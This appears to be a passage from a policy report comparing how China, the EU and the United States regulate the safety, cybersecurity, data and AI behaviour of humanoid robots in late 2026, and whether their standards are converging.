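On 2 December 2026, MIIT published the most important Chinese proposal, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). It invites comments until 9 December on nine proposed mandatory standards, at least three of which cover the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoids.

The ministry is still asking whether to begin these projects. The first six national standards took about 18 months from project approval to publication. The Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported that approval in April 2025. At the same pace, the mandatory standards would appear around mid-2028, and companies would probably then get time to comply.

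Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) describes the ethics proposal, which would require a humanoid to get informed consent before using personal data, protect people automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as face scans, and delete data after a set time. Whoever scrapped the robot would have to destroy its data permanently. This last requirement could matter for the warehouse robot, since its memory may hold months of video of the staff.

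Other parts of the proposal cover companion robots, which would have to keep reminding people that they are robots, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact and have a single control that turns off their emotional mode. Designers would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on the robots. Defining a test for "excessive" companionship will be harder than checking for an off switch.

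The science ministry issued its own ethics guidelines on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry a visible marker and that people should be able to suspend, adjust or terminate their operation. The guidelines apply to research and development and don't set a test that a finished robot must pass. Engineers also have yet to solve how to terminate a walking robot's operation safely.

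China is further ahead in regulating self-driving cars. It has issued a mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*).

### Selling the robot in China today

The warehouse robot needs government approval for its radio transmitters, but that approval doesn't cover the danger of the robot falling. Even without a mandatory humanoid standard, general product law makes the manufacturer responsible for unreasonable dangers. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 restricts the collection and export of personal data and sets stricter rules for biometric information.

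Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report security flaws to MIIT within two days of learning of them. The ministry can therefore know about a weakness in a robot before customers have a fix. This could help it coordinate repairs, but critics worry that Chinese intelligence agencies could use the information.

China also wants to give each humanoid an identity code. The HEIS committee proposed the idea in February, and a management platform opened in Beijing's E-Town district in June. The platform is meant to track each robot from development and manufacture to repair and recycling. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the format of the 29-character code.

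| Characters | What they identify |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | Individual robot |

After an accident, investigators could use the code to find out who made the robot and look up its repairs. They would still need a record of its software version, because otherwise identical robots may behave differently after an update. The Beijing government describes the codes as compulsory under a draft specification, but SESEC described that specification as being at the research stage. The proposed ethics standard would also require a unique code that no one can alter, which could make the scheme binding.

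### The EU's new machinery law

A robot needs a CE mark before it can go on sale in the EU. The manufacturer puts the mark on the robot to declare that it meets all the relevant EU laws. First, the manufacturer must assess the hazards, design out as many as it can, test the robot and keep a technical file. An importer must check that a foreign manufacturer has done this. National authorities can inspect the robot later and order it off the market.

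The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers have no period in which they can choose between the two, according to TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. EU product law applies the date to each individual machine, so a robot that enters the market on 19 January comes under the directive, while an identical one that enters the next day comes under the regulation. The American import ban, by contrast, lets a company keep selling any model that already had authorisation.

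The new law was written partly to address risks from AI and autonomous mobile machines, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The warehouse robot's maker will have to ensure that a foreseeable cyberattack on the robot's control system can't create a dangerous situation. The robot will also have to keep records of changes to its safety software for five years after each update, which could help investigators work out whether an update caused a fall.

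Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The architecture of a robot's software can therefore determine whether the robot needs outside assessment.

| How the robot uses machine learning | Must a notified body assess it? |
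|---|---|
| A learned model plans tasks, while conventional software handles all safety functions | Probably not |
| A learned model detects people or keeps the robot upright during a safety stop, but doesn't change after sale | Unclear |
| A learned model handles a safety function and keeps learning in use | Yes |

The middle row could describe many humanoids. Their learned models usually change only when the maker sends an update, so "self-evolving" may not fit, even though engineers find them just as hard to predict as models that do evolve on their own. A maker in this position would be wise to ask a notified body early, because a wrong guess could leave it with a finished robot that it can't legally sell.

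The EU's machinery rules exclude household appliances that come under its laws on electrical or radio equipment, so regulators may have to decide whether a home humanoid is a household appliance.

### The missing European standards

EU machinery law sets broad goals, such as preventing dangerous movement, and harmonised standards turn them into technical requirements. The standards are voluntary, but Intertek (2026) calls them the clearest and most defensible way to show compliance, because authorities presume that a product that meets a standard also meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

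The European Commission circulated a draft request for new machinery standards in July 2024 and formally asked the European standards bodies for them in January 2025. Nearly two years later, important standards are still missing. The planned international standard for balancing robots isn't due until about mid-2028, roughly 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, reports that harmonised machinery standards for AI aren't available either.

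Manufacturers must comply with the law anyway. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks using current technical standards and to take account of the latest science to limit their liability. For the warehouse robot, this means combining parts of the existing robot standards with the manufacturer's own evidence on falls. Two competent manufacturers could disagree about how much evidence is enough.

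### European cybersecurity rules

Since 1 August 2025, the Radio Equipment Directive has required internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU to protect networks and personal data. This applies to the warehouse robot because it has Wi-Fi. The manufacturer can do its own assessment if it fully applies the harmonised standards, EN 18031-1 for network protection and EN 18031-2 for personal data. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the robot.

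A company can lose the self-assessment option over something as small as a password setting. The EU accepted the EN 18031 standards with restrictions, one of which excludes products that let the user choose not to set a password. If the warehouse robot let users skip the password during setup, its maker couldn't rely on the standard alone.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a direct or indirect data connection, including parts sold separately and some of the remote services a product depends on, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to The Brussels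 Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month.

These reporting rules wouldn't have required companies to report most of the known robot flaws. UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, was demonstrated but not exploited, so the 24-hour deadline wouldn't have applied. China's two-day rule requires a company to report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it.

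The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, fix flaws without delay and sell products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities. That would probably stop Unitree from selling new G1s in the EU with the handheld-radio flaw that only new hardware can fix. Manufacturers will also have to provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. A developer quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) complains that the five years start again with every purchase. On that reading, a robot model sold until 2030 would need updates until 2035.

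Most products won't need an outside cybersecurity assessment under the Act, which reserves stricter procedures for listed categories such as firewalls, smart door locks and security cameras. Humanoids aren't listed, so the maker of the warehouse robot could normally do the assessment itself. A home robot sold mainly as a mobile security camera might fall into a stricter category, even if it were smaller and less dangerous than the warehouse robot.

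Manufacturers object to the order of the deadlines. The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions start to apply almost 11 months before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, so a company may have to assess the same control system twice. *Updated joint industry position on cybersecurity provisions*, a 2026 industry paper, asked the Commission to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity provisions until December 2027. In August, EUROGIP still listed 20 January 2027 as the regulation's start date, with no exception for cybersecurity. The complaint about duplicated work is reasonable, but new robots sold during a delay would not have to meet the machinery law's requirements for protection against attacks.

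### What the AI Act still requires

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Previously, a robot with high-risk AI would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

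The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. In the meantime, a manufacturer can show that its machine complies by using harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide it updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. A quality management standard can help a company organise its testing, but it doesn't limit how often a learned balance model may fail.

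The AI in the warehouse robot would count as high-risk under the product rules only if the law required an outside assessment and the AI was either a safety component or the product itself. It is unclear whether the phrase about "self-evolving" behaviour covers a frozen balance model. If it doesn't, the robot may avoid both assessment by a notified body and the high-risk AI requirements.

Other parts of the AI Act can apply to software that isn't part of the robot's safety system. The robot's voice assistant must make clear that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. An employer can't use the robot's cameras to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the employer used the robot's AI to monitor and evaluate staff, that use could make the system high-risk, and the rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027.

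| Date | What starts to apply in the EU | Outside assessment of the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Radio cybersecurity rules | Only if the maker doesn't fully apply the harmonised standards |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting | None |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | If safety functions have "self-evolving" behaviour |
| 11 December 2027 | Main Cyber Resilience Act duties | Normally none |
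| By 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI requirements for machinery | Linked to the machinery assessment |

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, governs video of workers and its transfer to countries such as China. The Data Act gives users access to data their connected products generate, so a warehouse owner could ask for the robot's joint readings as well as its maps. A new product liability directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective update will be able to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

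### What cybersecurity standards require of a robot

EN 18031 turns the EU's general radio rules into specific checks. The table applies some of these checks to the warehouse robot and to flaws researchers have found in real robots.

| Requirement | What the robot must do | Flaw it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Let only authorised people see data or change settings | Anyone on the Vision 60's own Wi-Fi could steer it |
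| Secure communication | Protect commands and data from eavesdropping and forgery | The G1's handheld controller used an unencrypted radio link |
| Secure updates | Check that new software is genuine before installing it | Attackers could obtain the keys that protect Unitree's updates |
| Safe handling of keys | Avoid using the same built-in secret in every robot | Unitree built shared keys into its robots |
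| Logging and deletion | Record security events and let the owner erase personal data | Few owners have records that would reveal spying |

These checks concern the robot more than its maker's servers, so they would have been less useful against the DJI Romo flaw, which was in the company's cloud. The Cyber Resilience Act should help more because it also covers remote processing that a product needs to perform its functions.

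Factories often use a different set of standards, IEC 62443, for industrial control systems. One part covers how a supplier develops its products and handles reports of flaws. Another sets technical requirements for components, such as verifying users, limiting what each user can do, protecting data and checking updates. A third helps the owner divide a network into zones, so that an intruder who gets into the robot can't easily reach the other zones.

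IEC 62443 has four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple tools, level 3 against skilled attackers with moderate resources, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources, such as governments. A buyer worried about foreign spying should therefore ask which level a certificate covers. Even level 4 offers little protection against a manufacturer that deliberately signs a malicious update, because the standard relies on the supplier being honest.

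One component requirement is difficult for walking robots. A device must be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack stops it from working normally. For a valve, engineers can often choose "off", but a humanoid needs a safe posture that it can reach even when part of its computer isn't working.

IEC 62443 is voluntary in all three markets. A certificate would be useful evidence in Europe, but it doesn't replace EN 18031, because authorities presume a product complies with the law only if it meets standards the EU has officially accepted.

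### The United States relies on employers and courts

Congress requires safety approval for new medicines but has never required it for robots. The warehouse robot needs FCC authorisation for its radio equipment, and a new model must also meet the origin rule or get an exemption. The FCC's process doesn't test whether the robot can stop without falling on someone.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the employer that uses the robot. It has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules require guards on dangerous machinery and a way to cut the power and lock it off during repairs. Employers must also protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. An employer could meet these duties by fencing off the humanoid and supporting it before anyone cuts the power.

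OSHA usually acts after a complaint, an inspection or an accident. In 2025, its maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, less than the average price of a humanoid. That fine alone may do little to persuade a company to redesign a warehouse, although the maximum for a wilful violation was ten times as high.

US employers can use ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, to plan an installation. The standard is voluntary, but ignoring it is risky because OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. It has the same gap for walking robots as ISO 10218.

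OSHA's electrical rules come closest to a compulsory outside check. They generally require workplace equipment to be certified by a recognised private laboratory if such laboratories certify that type of product. Certification mainly addresses electric shock and fire, so the warehouse owner would learn much less from it about falls.

A robot that greets customers or entertains visitors may need a different standard, UL 3300, which covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, including those used around the public. No federal law requires UL 3300 certification, but a retailer, landlord or insurer could demand it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of robots sold to households. Companies must tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

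If the warehouse robot fell on a worker, the employer's insurance would usually pay workers' compensation. The worker generally couldn't sue the employer, but could sue the manufacturer or seller over a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. Following R15.06 or UL 3300 would help the manufacturer's defence but wouldn't guarantee that it won. Compensation claims give companies a strong reason to make robots safe, but courts can act on them only after someone has been hurt, and a small start-up may have too little money to pay damages.

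American cybersecurity rules are similarly scattered. No federal law sets minimum security for every connected product. California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security. State privacy laws apply to some of the data a robot collects. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted certain transactions that would give people or companies linked to China access to large amounts of sensitive American data.

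### The three markets compared

The table gives the position of the warehouse robot in December 2026.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | General product law is binding. The first humanoid standards are recommended from April 2027, and mandatory ones are at the proposal stage. | The machinery law is binding and the new version applies from January 2027. The maker usually assesses the robot. | OSHA rules bind employers. R15.06 and UL 3300 are voluntary, and injured people can sue. |
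| Cybersecurity | Makers must report flaws within two days. There is no dedicated mandatory standard for humanoids yet. | Radio rules and reporting duties are binding. Broader product duties apply from December 2027. | There is no general federal product rule. Some state laws apply, and the origin rule restricts new foreign models. |
| Data | Personal data law is binding. The proposed ethics standard would add rules on consent, encryption and deletion. | The GDPR and the Data Act are binding. | State privacy laws vary. A federal rule restricts some bulk transfers to China. |
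| AI behaviour | Ethics guidelines cover research and development. A mandatory ethics standard is at the proposal stage. | Some AI Act duties already apply. High-risk requirements for machinery are due by August 2028. | There is no dedicated federal standard for a humanoid's AI. General safety and liability law applies. |
| Traceability | A 29-character code for each robot is planned but not yet compulsory nationwide. | Machines must carry identifying details, and safety-software records become compulsory in January 2027. | The FCC identifies the authorised model. There is no national register of individual robots. |

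## Are safety and cybersecurity standards converging or fragmenting?

Standards for factory robot arms have largely converged across the main markets, but those for humanoids are diverging on AI testing, data and identity codes. Nobody has yet published the most important humanoid standard, which would cover how a walking robot must keep its balance.

Standards converge to the extent that a company can sell one design in several markets using one set of test results. They converge only partly if it can sell the same robot in Shanghai and Stuttgart but has to test and document it separately for each. The table gives rough judgements of how far China, the EU and the United States accept the same designs and the same test results. It leaves out the American ban on foreign-produced robots, which isn't a standard.

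| Layer | Would one design do? | Would one set of test results do? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Yes | No tests needed |
| Mechanical hazards | Mostly for fixed arms, unknown for walking robots | Partly |
| Functional safety | Mostly | Partly |
| Cybersecurity | Probably, if it meets the strictest rules | Rarely |
| Data | Yes, with different storage and consent settings | No |
| AI behaviour | Unknown, because the tests are still new | No |
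| Traceability | Yes, with different labels and records | Mostly paperwork |

### Texts that already match

China's standard robot vocabulary, *GB/T 12643-2025* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), is identical to the international one, ISO 8373:2021. France, India and Japan have also adopted the international text, according to a catalogue entry for ISO (2021). China's version appeared more than three years after the original, and ISO has already sent its members a draft of the next edition.

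Countries may disagree about what a humanoid is even with a shared vocabulary. Xinhua reports that the guideline China's industry ministry (MIIT) drafted in August 2026 defines humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" that can perform complex tasks autonomously. A robot that a person controls the whole time might not meet that definition.

The strongest example of convergence is ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), reports that Europe approved the 2025 edition of Part 1 "without any changes". The American version, ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025), reproduces both parts in full under the number R15.06. Van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that Canada was preparing to publish the same material as Z434.

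China has also adopted ISO 10218, but in older editions. GB 11291.1-2011 follows the 2006 edition of Part 1, and in April 2025 a Chinese library's record for ISO 10218-1:2025 still listed the Chinese standard as current. *GB/T 20867.1—2024* (2024) gives engineers new guidance on applying GB 11291.1, although ISO replaced the 2006 edition in 2011.

The edition of ISO 10218 that a market uses can affect a robot's design. The previous edition generally required performance level d, with enough backup that no single fault disables a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition instead sets a default for each function, with a lower one for emergency stops, and creates a class of very weak robots that usually need only level b. A robot cell designed to the new defaults could therefore fail an inspection based on the previous edition. If a company designed to the older, stricter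 requirement, it could probably use the same stop circuit in all three markets.

Engineers in the three markets also calculate the reliability of safety functions in much the same way. *GB 11291.1-2011* (2011) relies on Chinese standards identical to the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels, and the 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1, which defines stop categories. The shared method doesn't solve the problem of walking robots, because nobody knows the failure rate of their balance software.

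Identical texts can still have different legal effects. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sell their standards, sued over copyright. European standards bodies then stopped proposing new texts based on ISO or IEC standards for official listing. According to IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal*, just over 200 of the roughly 800 listed machinery standards are based on ISO or IEC standards.

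The European Commission and ISO reached an agreement in October 2025, but the EU didn't list ISO 10218 until 7 September 2026, 19 months after ISO published it. During those 19 months, European and American engineers had the same text, but following it gave a European manufacturer no legal presumption that its robot was safe. The listing is under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027, so the standard will probably need to be listed again.

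### Will the balancing standard converge?

Europe plans to adopt ISO 25785-1, the standard for self-balancing robots, as prEN ISO 25785-1, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. A competing European text is unlikely because European standards bodies have an agreement with ISO to develop identical texts in parallel. IBF Solutions also reports that a European standard with no international basis needs unanimous approval from the national bodies. The United States will probably adopt ISO 25785-1 too, since it adopted ISO 10218 in full.

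China is harder to predict. Its first six national humanoid standards are voluntary and mostly cover functions and performance, so China could still adopt the ISO text later. The proposed mandatory standard for mechanical safety could make that harder, especially as it may appear at about the same time as the ISO standard.

World Trade Organization rules favour convergence. Members must base mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. China could argue, with some merit, that ISO 25785-1 is inappropriate for many of its robots because the standard covers only workplaces closed to the public.

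### Who proposes the international standards?

ISO's robotics committee has 33 participating countries and a Swedish secretariat, according to ISO. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so if all 33 voted, China would need 21 others to vote with it.

China leads the committee's work on humanoid training data. The convenor and project leader come from the same Beijing institute, and the group has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The standard, ISO 26264-1, was still a working draft in April, when the Pudong government announced in *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026) that China had launched it. It reached the committee-draft stage on 30 June, according to ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*.

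Several people working on the standard explain its purpose in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). A recording of a robot's joint angles is hard to reuse without a record of the robot's shape, the task it attempted and whether it succeeded. The clocks on different sensors also have to agree. In one example from mobile robots, an offset of 849 milliseconds between two machines led to a speed estimate of 2.34 metres per second when the true speed was 6.30.

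Liu and colleagues want every dataset to carry a "passport" with three kinds of information:

- the robot, scene, task, actions and result
- the timing, calibration and coordinate systems of its sensors
- the data's origin, quality, usage rights and known faults

They don't want the standard to prescribe a type of robot, a learning method or a way of collecting data. An American company could then follow it without buying Chinese technology or copying a Chinese company's sensors.

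There is some evidence that China is using the ISO project to spread its own standards. The Pudong government wants to "integrate Chinese standards into the global system", and China had its own standards for humanoid datasets before the project began. Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards* describes the launch of those standards in 2025, along with the first Chinese certificate for a humanoid dataset.

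But other countries could influence the ISO text from the start. Britain invited comments on the proposal until 3 December 2025, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 26264-1*, and DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* names a German committee that follows the work. So far the project looks more like a merger of national approaches than an export of Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues propose later parts for grasping, walking, human contact and decision-making. These would define the phases of a task and what counts as failure, and Chinese companies would gain more from them if the definitions matched data they already had.

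Chinese organisations are active in other international bodies too. In 2025, the IEC published IEC 63310, a Chinese-led standard for robots that help older people at home. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, China Mobile and China Unicom's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2025) sought a standard for care and companion robots in smart homes. Neither is specific to humanoids.

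The ITU is a more plausible route for spreading national rules, because governments and telecoms companies dominate it and most robot-safety engineers work elsewhere. Its standards are voluntary, but countries without the staff to write their own may adopt them.

### Where the rules are splitting

There are too many competing tests for AI behaviour. In China, more than 40 institutions worked with CAICT, a state research institute, on a framework for testing embodied AI, which took effect on 1 June 2026, according to CGTN (2026). The China Electronics Standardization Institute has its own benchmark, EIbench. The ITU lists a third framework. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has two projects under way. It says one would assess individual functions, whole systems and practical applications. The other, *Standard for Embodied Intelligence Capability Requirements and Assessment Methodology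 in Industry*, would define maturity levels for industrial systems.

A robot could run all five sets of tests without design changes, but the scores wouldn't be comparable. Having several competing tests may help at this stage, since nobody has shown which ones predict how a humanoid will behave at work. It becomes a problem when a government or a large buyer requires one of them.

China's own committees also overlap. SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* suggests that the humanoid committee, MIIT/TC08, will complicate an existing rivalry between two AI committees. One engineer holds posts in both MIIT/TC08 and the older AI committee's working group on embodied AI, which should help the two groups coordinate.

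MIIT/TC08 is also less open to foreigners than some earlier Chinese standards work. The Shanghai arm of DEKRA, a German testing company, helped draft the 2024 guidance on industrial robots, whereas the companies represented on MIIT/TC08 are all Chinese-owned. More than half of the committee's 76 members come from these companies, and its vice-chairs include executives from Unitree and AgiBot.

Identity codes and privacy rules vary by market, but complying with them requires few mechanical changes to a robot. A company can print China's 29-character code on the robot, keep separate software records for Europe, and store video in the country where the robot works. Running separate servers costs money, though, and prevents the company from pooling all its recordings to train one model.

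Encrypted links, signed updates and a different key in every robot would help a manufacturer satisfy both European cybersecurity rules and the voluntary IEC 62443 standards. China's draft guideline also covers cybersecurity and data protection, according to eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028*, but the detailed requirements don't exist yet. Reporting duties already differ, so a manufacturer may have to report the same flaw to Chinese and European authorities on different deadlines.

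### One robot, several certificates

AgiBot announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had certificates for China, the EU and the United States. This shows that a Chinese company can sell one design under several sets of rules, but AgiBot needed separate approvals. The American approval, from the FCC, covered radio equipment. No common test of balance exists, so the certificates cannot show that the A2 passed one.

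Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts test results or certificates from approved bodies in another. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 that covers radio equipment, among other products, but not machinery. China has no general agreement of this kind with either for robot safety. The IEC runs a scheme that lets laboratories in all three markets reuse each other's reports on electrical safety, though a national body can still ask for extra tests. The scheme would reduce a humanoid maker's work on shock and fire hazards but not on falls.

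Politics increasingly affects which radio tests regulators accept. In 2025, the FCC began withdrawing recognition from laboratories with ties to the Chinese government. A Chinese manufacturer may therefore have to repeat a test at another laboratory even if the first test was accurate.

### An origin rule is not a safety standard

A company can meet an unfamiliar standard by redesigning or retesting its robot. If European rules require a password, for example, the manufacturer can change the setup screen. The American import ban instead applies to foreign-produced robots with certain features. CAICT's *United States* summarises these features, such as weight and connection speed, and none of them measures safety. A humanoid built in Ohio from American parts would pass the origin test even if it were less safe than one built in Hangzhou, which would count as foreign-produced.

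Officials do consider security for a Conditional Approval, but even that approval requires a plan for American production, a requirement that changes to the robot itself cannot meet.

Even full agreement on standards would therefore leave the ban in place, and lifting the ban wouldn't give American laboratories a way to test a humanoid's balance. News reports that treat the ban as a split in technical standards exaggerate how much safety engineers disagree.

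### Why do the rules differ?

Immature technology explains most of the gap in safety standards. Prather says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing rules suit static, isolated machines, and engineers still have no agreed measure of stability. ISO's balancing standard is also expected to take about twice as long as China's first six standards did, and China has good reason not to wait because it has so many humanoid makers. Chinese developers also want common rules at home. Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that inconsistent data formats force developers to duplicate work, according to an article on the World Internet Conference website.

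Differences persist even when standards share the same text because legal systems treat that text differently, and better technology won't change this. R15.06 is voluntary in the United States, as Mehta (2025) notes in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*. In Europe, the same requirements give a manufacturer a legal presumption of safety, and China's older version carries the GB prefix of a mandatory standard.

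Strategy best explains the American origin rule and why all the companies in MIIT/TC08 are Chinese. It explains China's early technical standards less well, because a government that only wanted to shape its own industry would have had less reason to take the data project to ISO. The motives can also coexist, since Chinese engineers may want a useful data format while officials hope it favours Chinese companies.

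The strategic explanation can be tested around 2028. If the ISO standard for balancing robots is ready by then and China still writes a conflicting rule without a technical reason, immaturity will no longer be a good explanation for the conflict.

### What happened with mobile phones

Mobile network standards split and later merged. In 2000, the ITU accepted several technologies for third-generation (3G) phones, including a Chinese one called TD-SCDMA. It sent and received on the same frequency at alternating times, whereas the leading European and American systems used separate frequencies. In January 2009, China assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the world's largest operator, and the two foreign technologies to competing operators.

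The Chinese system supported domestic equipment makers but left China Mobile with a smaller choice of phones. China Mobile didn't officially offer the iPhone until 2014, after it had moved to fourth-generation (4G) technology. The main 4G standard, LTE, included one mode for sending and receiving at alternating times and another for doing so on separate frequencies. Chipmakers could support both modes on one chip, and operators could share the lower costs. By the time 5G arrived, the industry had a single global standard.

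The Chinese contribution survived as one mode of a common system. Something similar could happen with humanoid datasets, because a recording becomes more valuable when more companies can use it. Safety standards face less commercial pressure to converge, because a robot in a German warehouse doesn't need to work with a robot in China the way a phone needs to connect to a network abroad.

5G also shows the limits of convergence. Huawei helped write the global standard and builds equipment that meets it, but the United States still bars that equipment.

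### Who pays for the differences?

Testing robots to separate standards for each market costs small manufacturers more per robot. Suppose that selling in two extra markets requires two more sets of tests, and that each set costs $200,000. AgiBot could spread the $400,000 over the 9,700 humanoids it shipped in the first half of 2026, at about $41 per robot. A start-up that sold 50 would pay $8,000 per robot, more than half the list price of a Unitree G1. It might decide to sell in only one market, even if its robot was safe enough for all of them.

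Buyers in countries without their own humanoid rules may be unable to compare the safety of imported robots. A warehouse in Brazil might receive one robot with a Chinese performance certificate and another with a European manufacturer's declaration. The owner could not tell from these documents which robot was less likely to fall, and the country may have no laboratory that could test them. China already accounts for more than half of the world's humanoid models, according to MIIT, so these buyers will probably see Chinese test results more often than any others.

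The people near the robots have the least influence over these choices. A manufacturer could include a certified safety controller in the European version of a humanoid and leave it out where no law requires one. Workers or visitors to a shop could not tell that the part was missing, because the robot would look the same. An employer could prevent this by requiring the stricter standard in the purchase contract, but no standard yet exists for a walking robot's balance.
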